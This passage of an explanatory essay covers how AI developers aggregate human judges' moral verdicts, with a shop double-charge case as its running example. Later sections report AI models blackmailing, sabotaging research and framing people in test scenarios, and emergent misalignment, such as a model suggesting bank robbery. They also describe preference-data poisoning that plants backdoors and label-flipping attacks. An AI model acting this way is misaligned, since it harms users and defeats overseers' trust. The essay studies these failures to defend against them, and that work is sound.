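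The researchers built these rules into SocialBot, a dialogue system that shares users' likes and dislikes only with permission. It answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict. In one, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer under the rules is "I can't say". The test results confirm that the system follows its rules, but real users may mean something else. Plato may well have meant the second statement as an exception that lets SocialBot tell Socrates about juice.

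The method also reduces duties to permissions. When Karli says the assistant must share her health conditions with her children, the assistant learns only that it may share them. It checks whether a planned act is allowed, but it never acts because of an instruction. An AI assistant built this way for a shop would never email a customer just because the owner had made it a duty.

Olson and colleagues handle only one person's norms at a time, while belief functions combine many people's views but don't account for changes of mind. A system could work out each person's current view from the order of their statements, then combine those views, weighting them by reliability. This would also stop speakers from gaining influence by repeating themselves. Olson thinks joining the two approaches will be necessary but leaves it to future work.

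## When the sources are biased, mistaken together or ill-intentioned

Weighting people by reliability works when most of them are reliable enough to make the unreliable ones identifiable. It fails when most judges make the same mistake, and a saboteur can earn a high weight before misusing it. Developers therefore need to know when extra judges add evidence, and what else can protect a system when they don't.

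### Condorcet's jury theorem and its reverse

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is right. Each judge is right with probability p, and the judges make their mistakes independently. The chance that a majority of nine is right is then the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

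C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k),

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. As the group grows, that figure approaches 100%.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 27% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens when judges are right 60% of the time on average but share a blind spot.

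| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 80% of the time on two-thirds of cases, 20% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 67% |

For example, the judges in the shop case might handle most billing errors well but wrongly believe that banks always notify customers of refunds. Where that belief matters, most of them give the wrong answer. Adding judges who share it only enlarges the wrong majority, so the group's accuracy can never rise above two-thirds. The judges therefore have to be right more often than wrong on the kind of case in question, not just on average.

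With three statuses to choose from, judges can be right less than half the time and still be useful. If 40% of them pick the true status and 30% pick each of the others, a large enough group will give the true status the most votes.

### Whether judges are more often right than wrong

Developers can test judges on questions of fact by using cases with known answers. Coyne accepts Condorcet's reasoning as a possible defence of reducing verdicts on facts to a single yes or no, but notes that some researchers doubt that adding judges always strengthens the evidence.

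Moral questions are harder because developers seldom have an answer key, and agreement between judges can't replace one. If two independent judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 52% whether p is 60% or 40%. Dawid and Skene's method has the same limitation. Because it starts from the majority's answers, it would rate a group of judges who are usually wrong as usually right.

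Undisputed moral cases can test judges as well as exemplars, but they are the least likely to reveal a shared blind spot. In the table's last column, a test drawn only from the ordinary two-thirds of cases would estimate each judge's accuracy at 80%.

If moral questions have no answer independent of what people think, p has no meaning and the theorem doesn't apply. Fairness may still be a reason to let the majority decide. If moral questions do have such answers, there is reason to be cautious about trusting majorities, since they have supported slavery and opposed votes for women. A defender could reply that many of those majorities relied on false factual beliefs and excluded the people they harmed. This is a reason to choose judges from many backgrounds and give them the facts, but it doesn't show that they will be right more than half the time. It is similarly hard to show that judges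 are worse than chance, because that claim also rests on a moral judgement.

### Four failures and their signs

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that data labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that how a platform hires them also affects which preferences it observes. It helps to separate four failures, because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

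| Failure | Typical sign | Do more judges help? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Mistakes scattered across subjects, and different answers when the same question returns | Yes |
| Bias shared by a pool | Judges agree with one another but not with judges recruited elsewhere | Only if they come from outside the pool |
| Strategic misreporting | Answers grow more extreme when judges know that exaggeration pays | It depends on the aggregation rule |
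| Deliberate poisoning | Good answers on most items, with wrong ones concentrated on one subject or cue | Only if they judge the same kind of item |

Carelessness is the easiest problem to handle. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting unvetted users' feedback by a quality signal based on the performance gap between models. Users who often prefer the weaker model's answers are probably not reading closely, though some may just have unusual taste.

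Attention checks do little against the other failures. A biased judge can pay full attention, and a saboteur has good reason to pass the checks. Poisoning also resembles honest dissent, because both cluster on one subject. Asking judges for their reasons and checking whether other groups of judges share the view both help to tell them apart, but neither test is conclusive.

### Judges who exaggerate

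A strategic judge reports a view other than their own to influence the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard reward-model training encourages this because it ranks responses by Borda count.

In the earlier Borda example, telling and refunding had an average win rate of 72%, against 67% for the voucher. One of the nine judges ranked the voucher first, telling and refunding second and the silent refund last. If that judge falsely ranks telling and refunding last, its win rate drops to 67%, level with the voucher. The same lie would not change the result under the Copeland rule, because telling and refunding would still win both of its majority contests.

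A method is strategyproof if no judge can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for learning from judges with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic judge can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

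They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method gives k judges at most 1/k of the total benefit that the best policy would give them, however much data it has. The proof turns any such method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The fixed voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be worthless to everybody.

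The limit applies when the possible preferences and policies are unrestricted. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by making an extra assumption and using medians. Their method estimates how much weight each judge puts on each feature of a response, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses cautiously within the range of uncertainty. If five judges put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on friendliness, the mean and the median are both 3. If the fifth judge claims a weight of 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

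With real data the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can shift the median. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per judge, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. The method also assumes that the system can change each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for language because a friendlier email is often longer.

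In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's preferences, work out which of two options that person would choose on each question the system will face, and count these choices as votes. People gain nothing by exaggerating a preference, because its strength doesn't affect the vote. They prove that such voting is strategyproof if each person's overall benefit is the sum of the benefits from the separate questions. The drawback is that five people with a slight preference outvote four with a strong one. Random dictatorship, which follows one person chosen by lot, is also strategyproof.

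The summing assumption fails when questions are linked, as in the shop. Six judges say that telling the customer is required, and three of them strongly object to also requiring a refund. If two of those three would rather require only a refund than both duties, they can falsely vote against telling, and the requirement to tell then loses by 5 to 4.

Developers can also pay for honesty. The survey for economists describes older schemes that reward truthful answers when nobody knows the right one. In one, the Bayesian truth serum, each judge gives a verdict and predicts how the others will answer, and earns more if that verdict proves more common than the group predicted. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that workers may misreport to gain influence or pay, and that earlier payment schemes for language models dealt with only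 one worker's feedback. Payment does little to deter someone who cares more about the assistant's politics than about the fee. It also rewards sincerity, so a sincerely biased judge earns as much as a sound one.

### Poisoned comparisons

A poisoner wants the system to learn something the developers would reject. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the most realistic threat is a malicious judge who can change the labels but not the prompts or responses. Checking the prompts and responses for harmful material would not catch this judge.

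Even a small amount of bad data can corrupt a model's behaviour. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data embedded a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears. Each of the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT supplied, on average, five times that share (2.5%) of the human data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a benchmark covering many models, in which small increases in the poisoned share could change behaviour disproportionately.

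A theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), is more reassuring. It found that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a dataset may need a large number of them to mislead the training. The findings are compatible if the attackers have different goals. An attacker who wants to change what an assistant does in ordinary cases has to outweigh all the honest data on those cases, while a backdoor concerns a situation on which honest judges may have provided no data. If so, average performance on ordinary questions is a poor test for poisoning.

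The risk remains when AI models act as judges. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports experiments in which a small model learned from human comparisons and then labelled the training data for a larger one. When the researchers poisoned the human comparisons, the small model passed the bias on. A few bad labels can therefore affect far more data than the saboteur saw.

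SAFER proposes breaking the reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then using the safety-related ones to find individual comparisons worth rechecking. This is more precise than discarding every statistically unusual label, which may also remove careful answers to hard cases.

### Steering a model with honest judges

The person who organises the judging can bias the result even if every judge is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who decides which judge sees which item, knowing how people answered in the past but not how they will answer now. In the shop, a collector who wanted silent refunds could send the double charges to the three judges who require only a refund, and the late parcels to the other six. Every judge would still do the same amount of work and answer truthfully.

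Liu and colleagues simulated this with existing records. In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot conversations, and each conversation had three judges with a fixed balance of men and women. A model trained on assignments that ignored past answers flagged 15.6% of new conversations as unsafe, compared with 72.4% when the collector used past answers to push the figure up. The effect was much smaller in another split of the same data, where the figures were 0% and 5%, and in a larger design the researchers could not rule out the possibility of no effect. In a separate test with ratings of road hazards, the collector could raise the share of videos flagged as dangerous by 12 percentage points or lower it by 9.

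Counting participants, in total or by group, would not reveal any of this, so auditors also need to see who judged what. As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues set some assignments by a rule that ignores people's answers. In the road test, this narrowed the gap between models steered in opposite directions without reducing participation. Even when assignments ignored past answers, chance differences between them led models in the larger design to disagree on 13% of decisions on average.

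### A learner taught an inverted world

If a whole dataset is wrong, no way of combining its verdicts will give the right answer. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) therefore adds principles that no amount of testimony can override. It starts with 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development. Some describe moral wrongs, such as hitting people, and others only breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. It then reverses the labels to create an "Inverted World" in which all these acts are obligatory.

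Two versions of their norm learner learned norms in this world. One used only the evidence, combined by Dempster's rule. The other also had five axioms. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. Before adopting a belief, this version checks whether the axioms and its background knowledge already determine the answer. If they do, it ignores the testimony.

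| Test cases | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| All moral cases | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Moral cases based on prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral cases based on the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions of the Inverted World | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The axioms blocked most of the bad moral teaching and almost none of the harmless customs. The learner rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which it connected with harm. It gave the wrong reason in two of the 28 correct moral cases. In one, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as a violation of freedom.

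Duties failed because of how prohibitions and duties pass from general acts to specific ones:

- If y is forbidden and doing x implies doing y, then x is forbidden.
- If x is required and doing x implies doing y, then y is required.

Kicking a dog implies harming it, so a ban on harm also bans kicking dogs. Sharing implies helping, but a duty to help does not create a duty to share, because one can help in other ways. The learner therefore had no basis for rejecting the lesson that sharing is wrong. Olson and Forbus connect this with Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave people to judge when and how much to do.

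They suggest setting more specific duties, such as donating once a year, or teaching the system to reason about what happens if it does nothing. In the shop, developers could replace "help customers" with "never leave a customer unaware of a double charge". This is a prohibition, so it covers every course of action in which the customer doesn't find out.

The rules can also produce contradictions. A surgeon's duty to cure a patient may require cutting, which is a kind of harm, so harm becomes both required and forbidden. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they identify dilemmas, but a system that has to act still needs a way to resolve them.

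The perfect score on prohibitions is inflated because the researchers added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, they also chose the label that fitted the axioms. The experiment shows that a learner can connect acts to principles and keep to them under pressure, but it doesn't test whether the principles are right.

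### Who chooses the axioms

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues for axioms using the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Tay was soon repeating abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it on the day of its release. Olson argues that a system that learns morality only from data can be right only by luck. Training it on good examples before release would not solve this, because later examples could override them.

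Someone has to write the axioms, and Olson raises the objection that the system then obeys its programmers instead of other people. Olson compares this to the theory that acts are right because God commands them. Olson replies that the principles should be extremely abstract, so that they depend less on any one society's outlook, but leaves the problem open.

People agree more easily on abstract principles, but much of their disagreement returns when they apply them. The ban on harming agents protects dogs only because the program's background knowledge classes a dog as an agent. Whoever writes that entry settles a moral question that the axiom leaves open. In the shop, all nine judges would probably accept a ban on treating customers unfairly and still disagree about whether a silent refund is unfair. Axioms are therefore most useful for acts that nearly everyone rejects, such as keeping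 the money, and give little help with the disputes that made the developers consult the judges.

### Bad examples that spread

Under the all, some or none rule, one bad demonstrator can make one bad act permitted. In a language model, the damage can spread much further. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of the total on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

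Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice caused none. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where training included no bad examples, only higher scores for bad answers. Bad verdicts in RLHF may therefore generalise as bad demonstrations do.

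OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the result in terms of what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. A model that learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

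Other results complicate this explanation. Nadaf prevented the broad misbehaviour in a smaller model by removing such a pattern throughout training, but the model then failed to learn the narrow task too. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between ordinary flawed code and the course version, the course version did at least as much damage. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to cure its models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. OpenAI had reported a similarly quick cure with 120 examples of secure code.

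In the most systematic comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets. They measured how far each model's behaviour worsened on questions outside the training subject, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear link to model size. Deception increased in every model, though only marginally in the most resistant one. That model may have scored low because the training method barely altered its architecture. The most affected model also lost some of its general ability, which may have inflated its score.

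Wang and colleagues also found that data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. When they mixed correct and incorrect synthetic answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones. An assistant that learns from real shop workers is therefore unlikely to become broadly misaligned if one in ten of them kept the money. But a developer who collects examples of misconduct, for instance to teach the assistant to recognise it, should label them clearly as misconduct and test the trained model on unrelated subjects.

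### What people would judge after reflection

People would correct some of their mistakes if they knew more and thought longer, so one proposal is to combine the judgements they would make after reflection instead of those they make now. In the best-known version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), an AI system would work out what people would want if they were better informed and wiser, and act where those wishes agree.

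The proposal deals best with mistakes of fact, such as the false belief about bank notifications. It is less clear that reflection would resolve disagreements between people who agree on the facts. Reflection might also lead to different results depending on what people read, whom they talk to and in what order, so someone would have to choose the procedure. If an AI system predicts the outcome, nobody can check the prediction against what the people would have concluded.

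A survey of about 1,000 American online workers asked whether people would accept such results. They disagreed sharply on moral questions. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not think it immoral said strong evidence of consciousness in the fetus would not change their minds. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their moral views within ten years.

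Respondents were much more willing to accept a procedure. The survey described seven ways to arrive at good policy, including democracy, long thought and debate between well-intentioned experts. It also asked people to imagine a future society whose members were far more intelligent, educated and well-meaning than people today. Even when a procedure's result in that society contradicted their own view of abortion, people on average still agreed that the procedure would give good policy, except when it was following the views of friends and family.

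This is encouraging but weak evidence. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and respondents gave up nothing by accepting an imaginary defeat. Most also expected the procedures to support their own views, although this explained only part of their agreement. The sample did not represent the country, and the survey had no questions about AI.

Developers can try a modest version by giving judges the relevant facts, letting them discuss the case and asking them again. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also spread them, and judges who have discussed a case are no longer independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. If developers record each judge's verdict before and after the discussion, they can at least see whether people changed their minds because of a new fact or because they learned they were in the minority.

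## Training a model on the result and checking it

Suppose the developers have decided that, in the shop case, the assistant must tell the customer about a double charge and refund it, may add a voucher, and must not keep the money. To train a model on these rules, they usually have to convert them into scores or example responses, which loses some of the distinctions between them.

### How a single score blurs the statuses

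In the ideal case, RLHF weights each act's probability before training by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If two acts start out equally likely, their relative probability after training depends only on β times the difference in their rewards. A difference of 0.2 at β = 10 and a difference of 2 at β = 1 both give a product of 2, so in both cases the probability is split 88% to 12% in favour of the act with the higher reward.

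In the table, the model starts with three equally likely acts, which score 2, 1.8 and 0. If the acts scoring 2 and 1.8 are both permitted, strong optimisation has turned a slight preference into something close to a requirement. If the act scoring 2 is permitted and the act scoring 0 is forbidden, weak optimisation has left the model doing the forbidden act 12% of the time.

| Training | Tell and refund | Tell, refund, add a voucher | Keep the money |
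|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, β = 1 | 51.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| Single reward, β = 10 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 2 in a billion |
| β = 1, with keeping the money limited to 0.1% | 54.9% | 45.0% | 0.1% |

A single reward with β = 4 would be a fair compromise here. The assistant would keep the money about twice in 10,000 cases and still add a voucher in 31%. But this works only because one reward gap is ten times the other. Suppose six of the nine judges prefer telling and refunding to refunding silently because they think silence is wrong, and six prefer it to adding a voucher because they find vouchers gimmicky. Fitted separately, each pair has a reward gap of 0.69, and β = 10 turns each 2 to 1 split into odds of 1,024 to 1. The reward depends on how widely judges prefer a response, as the Borda result implies, and not on whether they consider the alternative forbidden.

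The result also depends on the model's starting probabilities. None of the ten workers offered a voucher, so a model trained to copy them would almost never offer one, and a moderately higher reward for doing so would raise that probability only slightly. Halpern and colleagues also point out that a reward model has to generalize to responses nobody compared, prompts nobody tested and people nobody asked.

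### A separate limit on forbidden acts

Developers can instead score forbidden acts on a separate scale, called cost, and train the model to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2023 as Safe RLHF. Their judges compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons can't do because they only rank responses.

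Training adjusts a penalty λ on the cost c until the limit holds, so r − λc replaces r in the formula. In the last row of the table, c is 1 for keeping the money and 0 for the other two acts, and λ settles at about 4.3. The penalty doesn't change the ratio of the two permitted acts, which stays at 55 to 45.

A model can meet a limit on its average failure rate while failing every time in one kind of case. If double charges make up one in 2,000 of the assistant's cases, it could keep the money every time and still meet a limit of 0.1%. Rectified Policy Optimization, a 2024 successor to Safe RLHF, therefore applies the constraint to every prompt. Setting a separate limit for each kind of case gives some of the same protection. To enforce a duty, the developers also have to penalize every way of neglecting it.

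A stricter approach is to put compliance with norms ahead of reward, as in the learning agent designed by Neufeld that Alcaraz builds on. If that priority is absolute, no amount of reward can justify a violation. This is a drawback when the assistant is unsure whether an act complies. If asking the owner to confirm a refund makes a violation even slightly less likely, the assistant should always ask, however much of the owner's time it takes.

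### Firm rules and adjustable defaults

AI companies can also write the statuses down and train the model to follow the text, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks. Some defaults, such as truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction, while others, such as tone, can change with the context.

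A default works well for the voucher, since the owner can decide whether to offer one. It works less well for the duty to tell the customer, because the owner could then switch off something that six of the nine judges consider required. But a hard rule would overrule the three judges who consider an email a courtesy, and any owner who agrees with them.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, so it organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and an updated "chain of command"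 for conflicting instructions, and adds a default of following relevant social norms. That default doesn't settle the shop case, where the judges disagree about what the norm is.

OpenAI (2025) warned in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that the spec's overarching goals were too broad to dictate what to do when they conflict. Examples can help with such cases if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

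The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude relies more on explained values and judgement, with a short list of "hard constraints" that no instruction can lift. These constraints only restrict what Claude does, so it can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Firm duties would not allow this, because an assistant that must tell the customer something can't comply by doing nothing, and two duties can conflict. This is a good practical reason to make most firm rules prohibitions, but duties then usually end up among the defaults or the values, where they have less protection.

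### Turning public disagreement into rule changes

OpenAI has tried to let public opinion change its rules. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which had informed some changes. *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account that August. The company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking.

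A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models proposed rule changes based on the largest disagreements, and the company reviewed the proposals internally.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes OpenAI's main decisions. OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because it could enable large-scale individual targeting. Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that change to do more research and product work.

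The refusal on political targeting is defensible, because participants judged single responses and had no reason to consider the effect that millions of such responses might have. But in Coyne's terms the participants provided evidence and had no authority, since the company decided what to do with their answers. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the firmest prohibitions. The researchers did not ask participants afterwards whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

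The study focused on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreement within the crowd for later. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) addressed that disagreement using criteria collected from the same participants. For each prompt, participants had rated criteria for what a response should do or avoid, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The cleaned data had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

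One version of the data keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it under one criterion, and should include relevant Islamic context under another. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

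The full version uses its own voting rule, which weights each criterion in proportion to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average therefore counts as much as one that a single person wrote and rated at 10. This gives considerable weight to criteria backed by only one person, including unreasonable ones. The ratings also measure how important a criterion is, not whether it makes an act required, permitted or forbidden.

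To test the criteria, the team showed new responses to 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. In both groups, the response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The full and short versions did almost equally well, but removing the conflicts may still have done harm, because a test of agreement with the average barely detects the loss of a minority's criteria.

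### Training on cases or on reasons

A model has to apply even a settled set of rules to situations that its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different kinds of training prepare Anthropic's models to do this. The tests used fictional situations that tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after further training on different data.

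| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the assistant resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 examples of the right act in almost the right situation, and it had little effect. The advice data worked far better, although its assistant only talks to a user and the dataset was 28 times smaller than the largest set of similar situations. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

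The advice data also gave the best results on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test. The model almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5, so this training had mainly made the test less informative. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

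These results are good evidence that copying the right act is not enough, but weaker evidence that reasons alone account for the difference. The instructions used to produce the better examples also asked for honesty, openness and deference to people, so the responses may have differed in more than their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues recommend combining principles with demonstrations, but say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They ran most of the experiments on small and mid-sized models.

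Nearly everyone also agrees that blackmail is wrong, whereas the judges in the shop case disagree about the reasons as well as the acts. A model that learns "customers are entitled to know what happens to their money" will probably apply it to pricing errors and late refunds too. That is useful if the principle is right, but if it is only one side's view, training on reasons spreads that view to cases the judges never considered.

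Anthropic had trained Claude 4 for safety almost entirely on conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues largely blame this for its misbehaviour. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations helped, even though no task needed the tools. An assistant that gives the right answer about double charges in a conversation may therefore still do the wrong thing when it has access to payments.

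### Checking what the model does

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how closely its models follow the Spec. The test has 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. Guo and Wolfe checked the notes against invented responses that people had labelled. The overall compliance rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, but it was also the grader and may have scored its own answers too highly.

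Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute figures, which don't weight prompts by importance. A single rate also merges different kinds of error. An assistant tested on 900 permitted acts and 100 forbidden ones would score 95% if it got all the permitted acts right and did half of the forbidden ones. The shop's developers could use a procedure that keeps the errors apart:

1. Recruit a fresh panel of judges, and write cases that played no part in training. Include some unlike the training cases, such as late parcels.
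2. Ask the panel whether the assistant may do each act and whether it may leave it undone.
3. Before seeing the answers, fix the rule that turns them into statuses and decide which splits count as undecided.
4. Run the assistant many times on each case in a test system with working tools. Give it no instruction about the act in some runs, tell it to do the act in others, and tell it to leave the act out in the rest.
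5. Report each kind of error separately, for the whole panel and for each group of judges.

The acts in step 2 have to differ in substance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents 233,319 comparisons by judges in five countries, reports that overly similar candidate responses make it harder to learn how people's values differ. If the acts were ten polite versions of "we have refunded you", the judgements would not reveal the dispute about silent refunds.

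The instructions in step 4 are needed to tell whether an assistant that never offers vouchers would refuse to offer one or just hasn't had a reason to. The panel should judge each case with the instruction included, since the owner's wishes can change what is permitted.

| Error | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly permitted | Does a forbidden act, or leaves a required one undone | Keeps the money |
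| Wrongly forbidden | Refuses a permitted act when told to do it | Refuses to add a voucher the owner has approved |
| Wrongly required | Does an optional act when told to leave it out | Adds a voucher after the owner has stopped offering them |

The developers should count neglected duties separately within the first row. In the inverted-world experiment, axioms protected the prohibitions but not the duty to help, so a good result on forbidden acts is weak evidence about how the model handles required ones.

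Developers also need to set a tolerance for each type of error, and showing that an error is rare takes many runs. If an assistant makes no mistakes in n independent runs, the developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on 596 representative prompts, for example, would still be consistent with an error rate of 0.5%. To show that the assistant keeps the money less than once in 1,000 double charges, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. These runs should cover many versions of the case, because repeating one email 3,000 times tests only that email.

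The breakdown by group can reveal an error that is hard to see in the average. Suppose the assistant refunds the customer without telling them in 15% of cases and does both in the rest. Judges who require the assistant to tell the customer would count 15% of its acts as wrong, and judges who require only the refund would count none. If the panel divides like the original nine judges, the average is 10%, which matches neither group's judgement. The developers should also compare groups by country, age or experience as customers, provided each group is large enough for a difference to be meaningful.

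The developers might count an act as forbidden if at least 70% of the panel forbid it, permitted if at most 30% do, and undecided otherwise. For example, a silent refund that 60 of 90 judges forbid would be undecided. The developers should report how many acts are undecided, since a wide enough undecided range would make almost any assistant look accurate. They should also avoid training on the majority's answer to an undecided case as if it were settled.

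The assistant still has to do something in these cases. It can first look for an act that every group permits, which for a double charge is telling the customer and refunding the money. When the email is down, there is no such act. In the February 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction when two top-level principles conflicted. That is sensible for an assistant deciding whether to answer a dangerous question, but with a double charge, inaction means keeping the money, the one act that all nine judges forbid. A better default is to take a step the shop can reverse, such as setting the second charge aside, and ask the owner. The rule also needs a deadline. If the owner hasn't replied by the time the email works again, the assistant should tell the customer and refund the charge.
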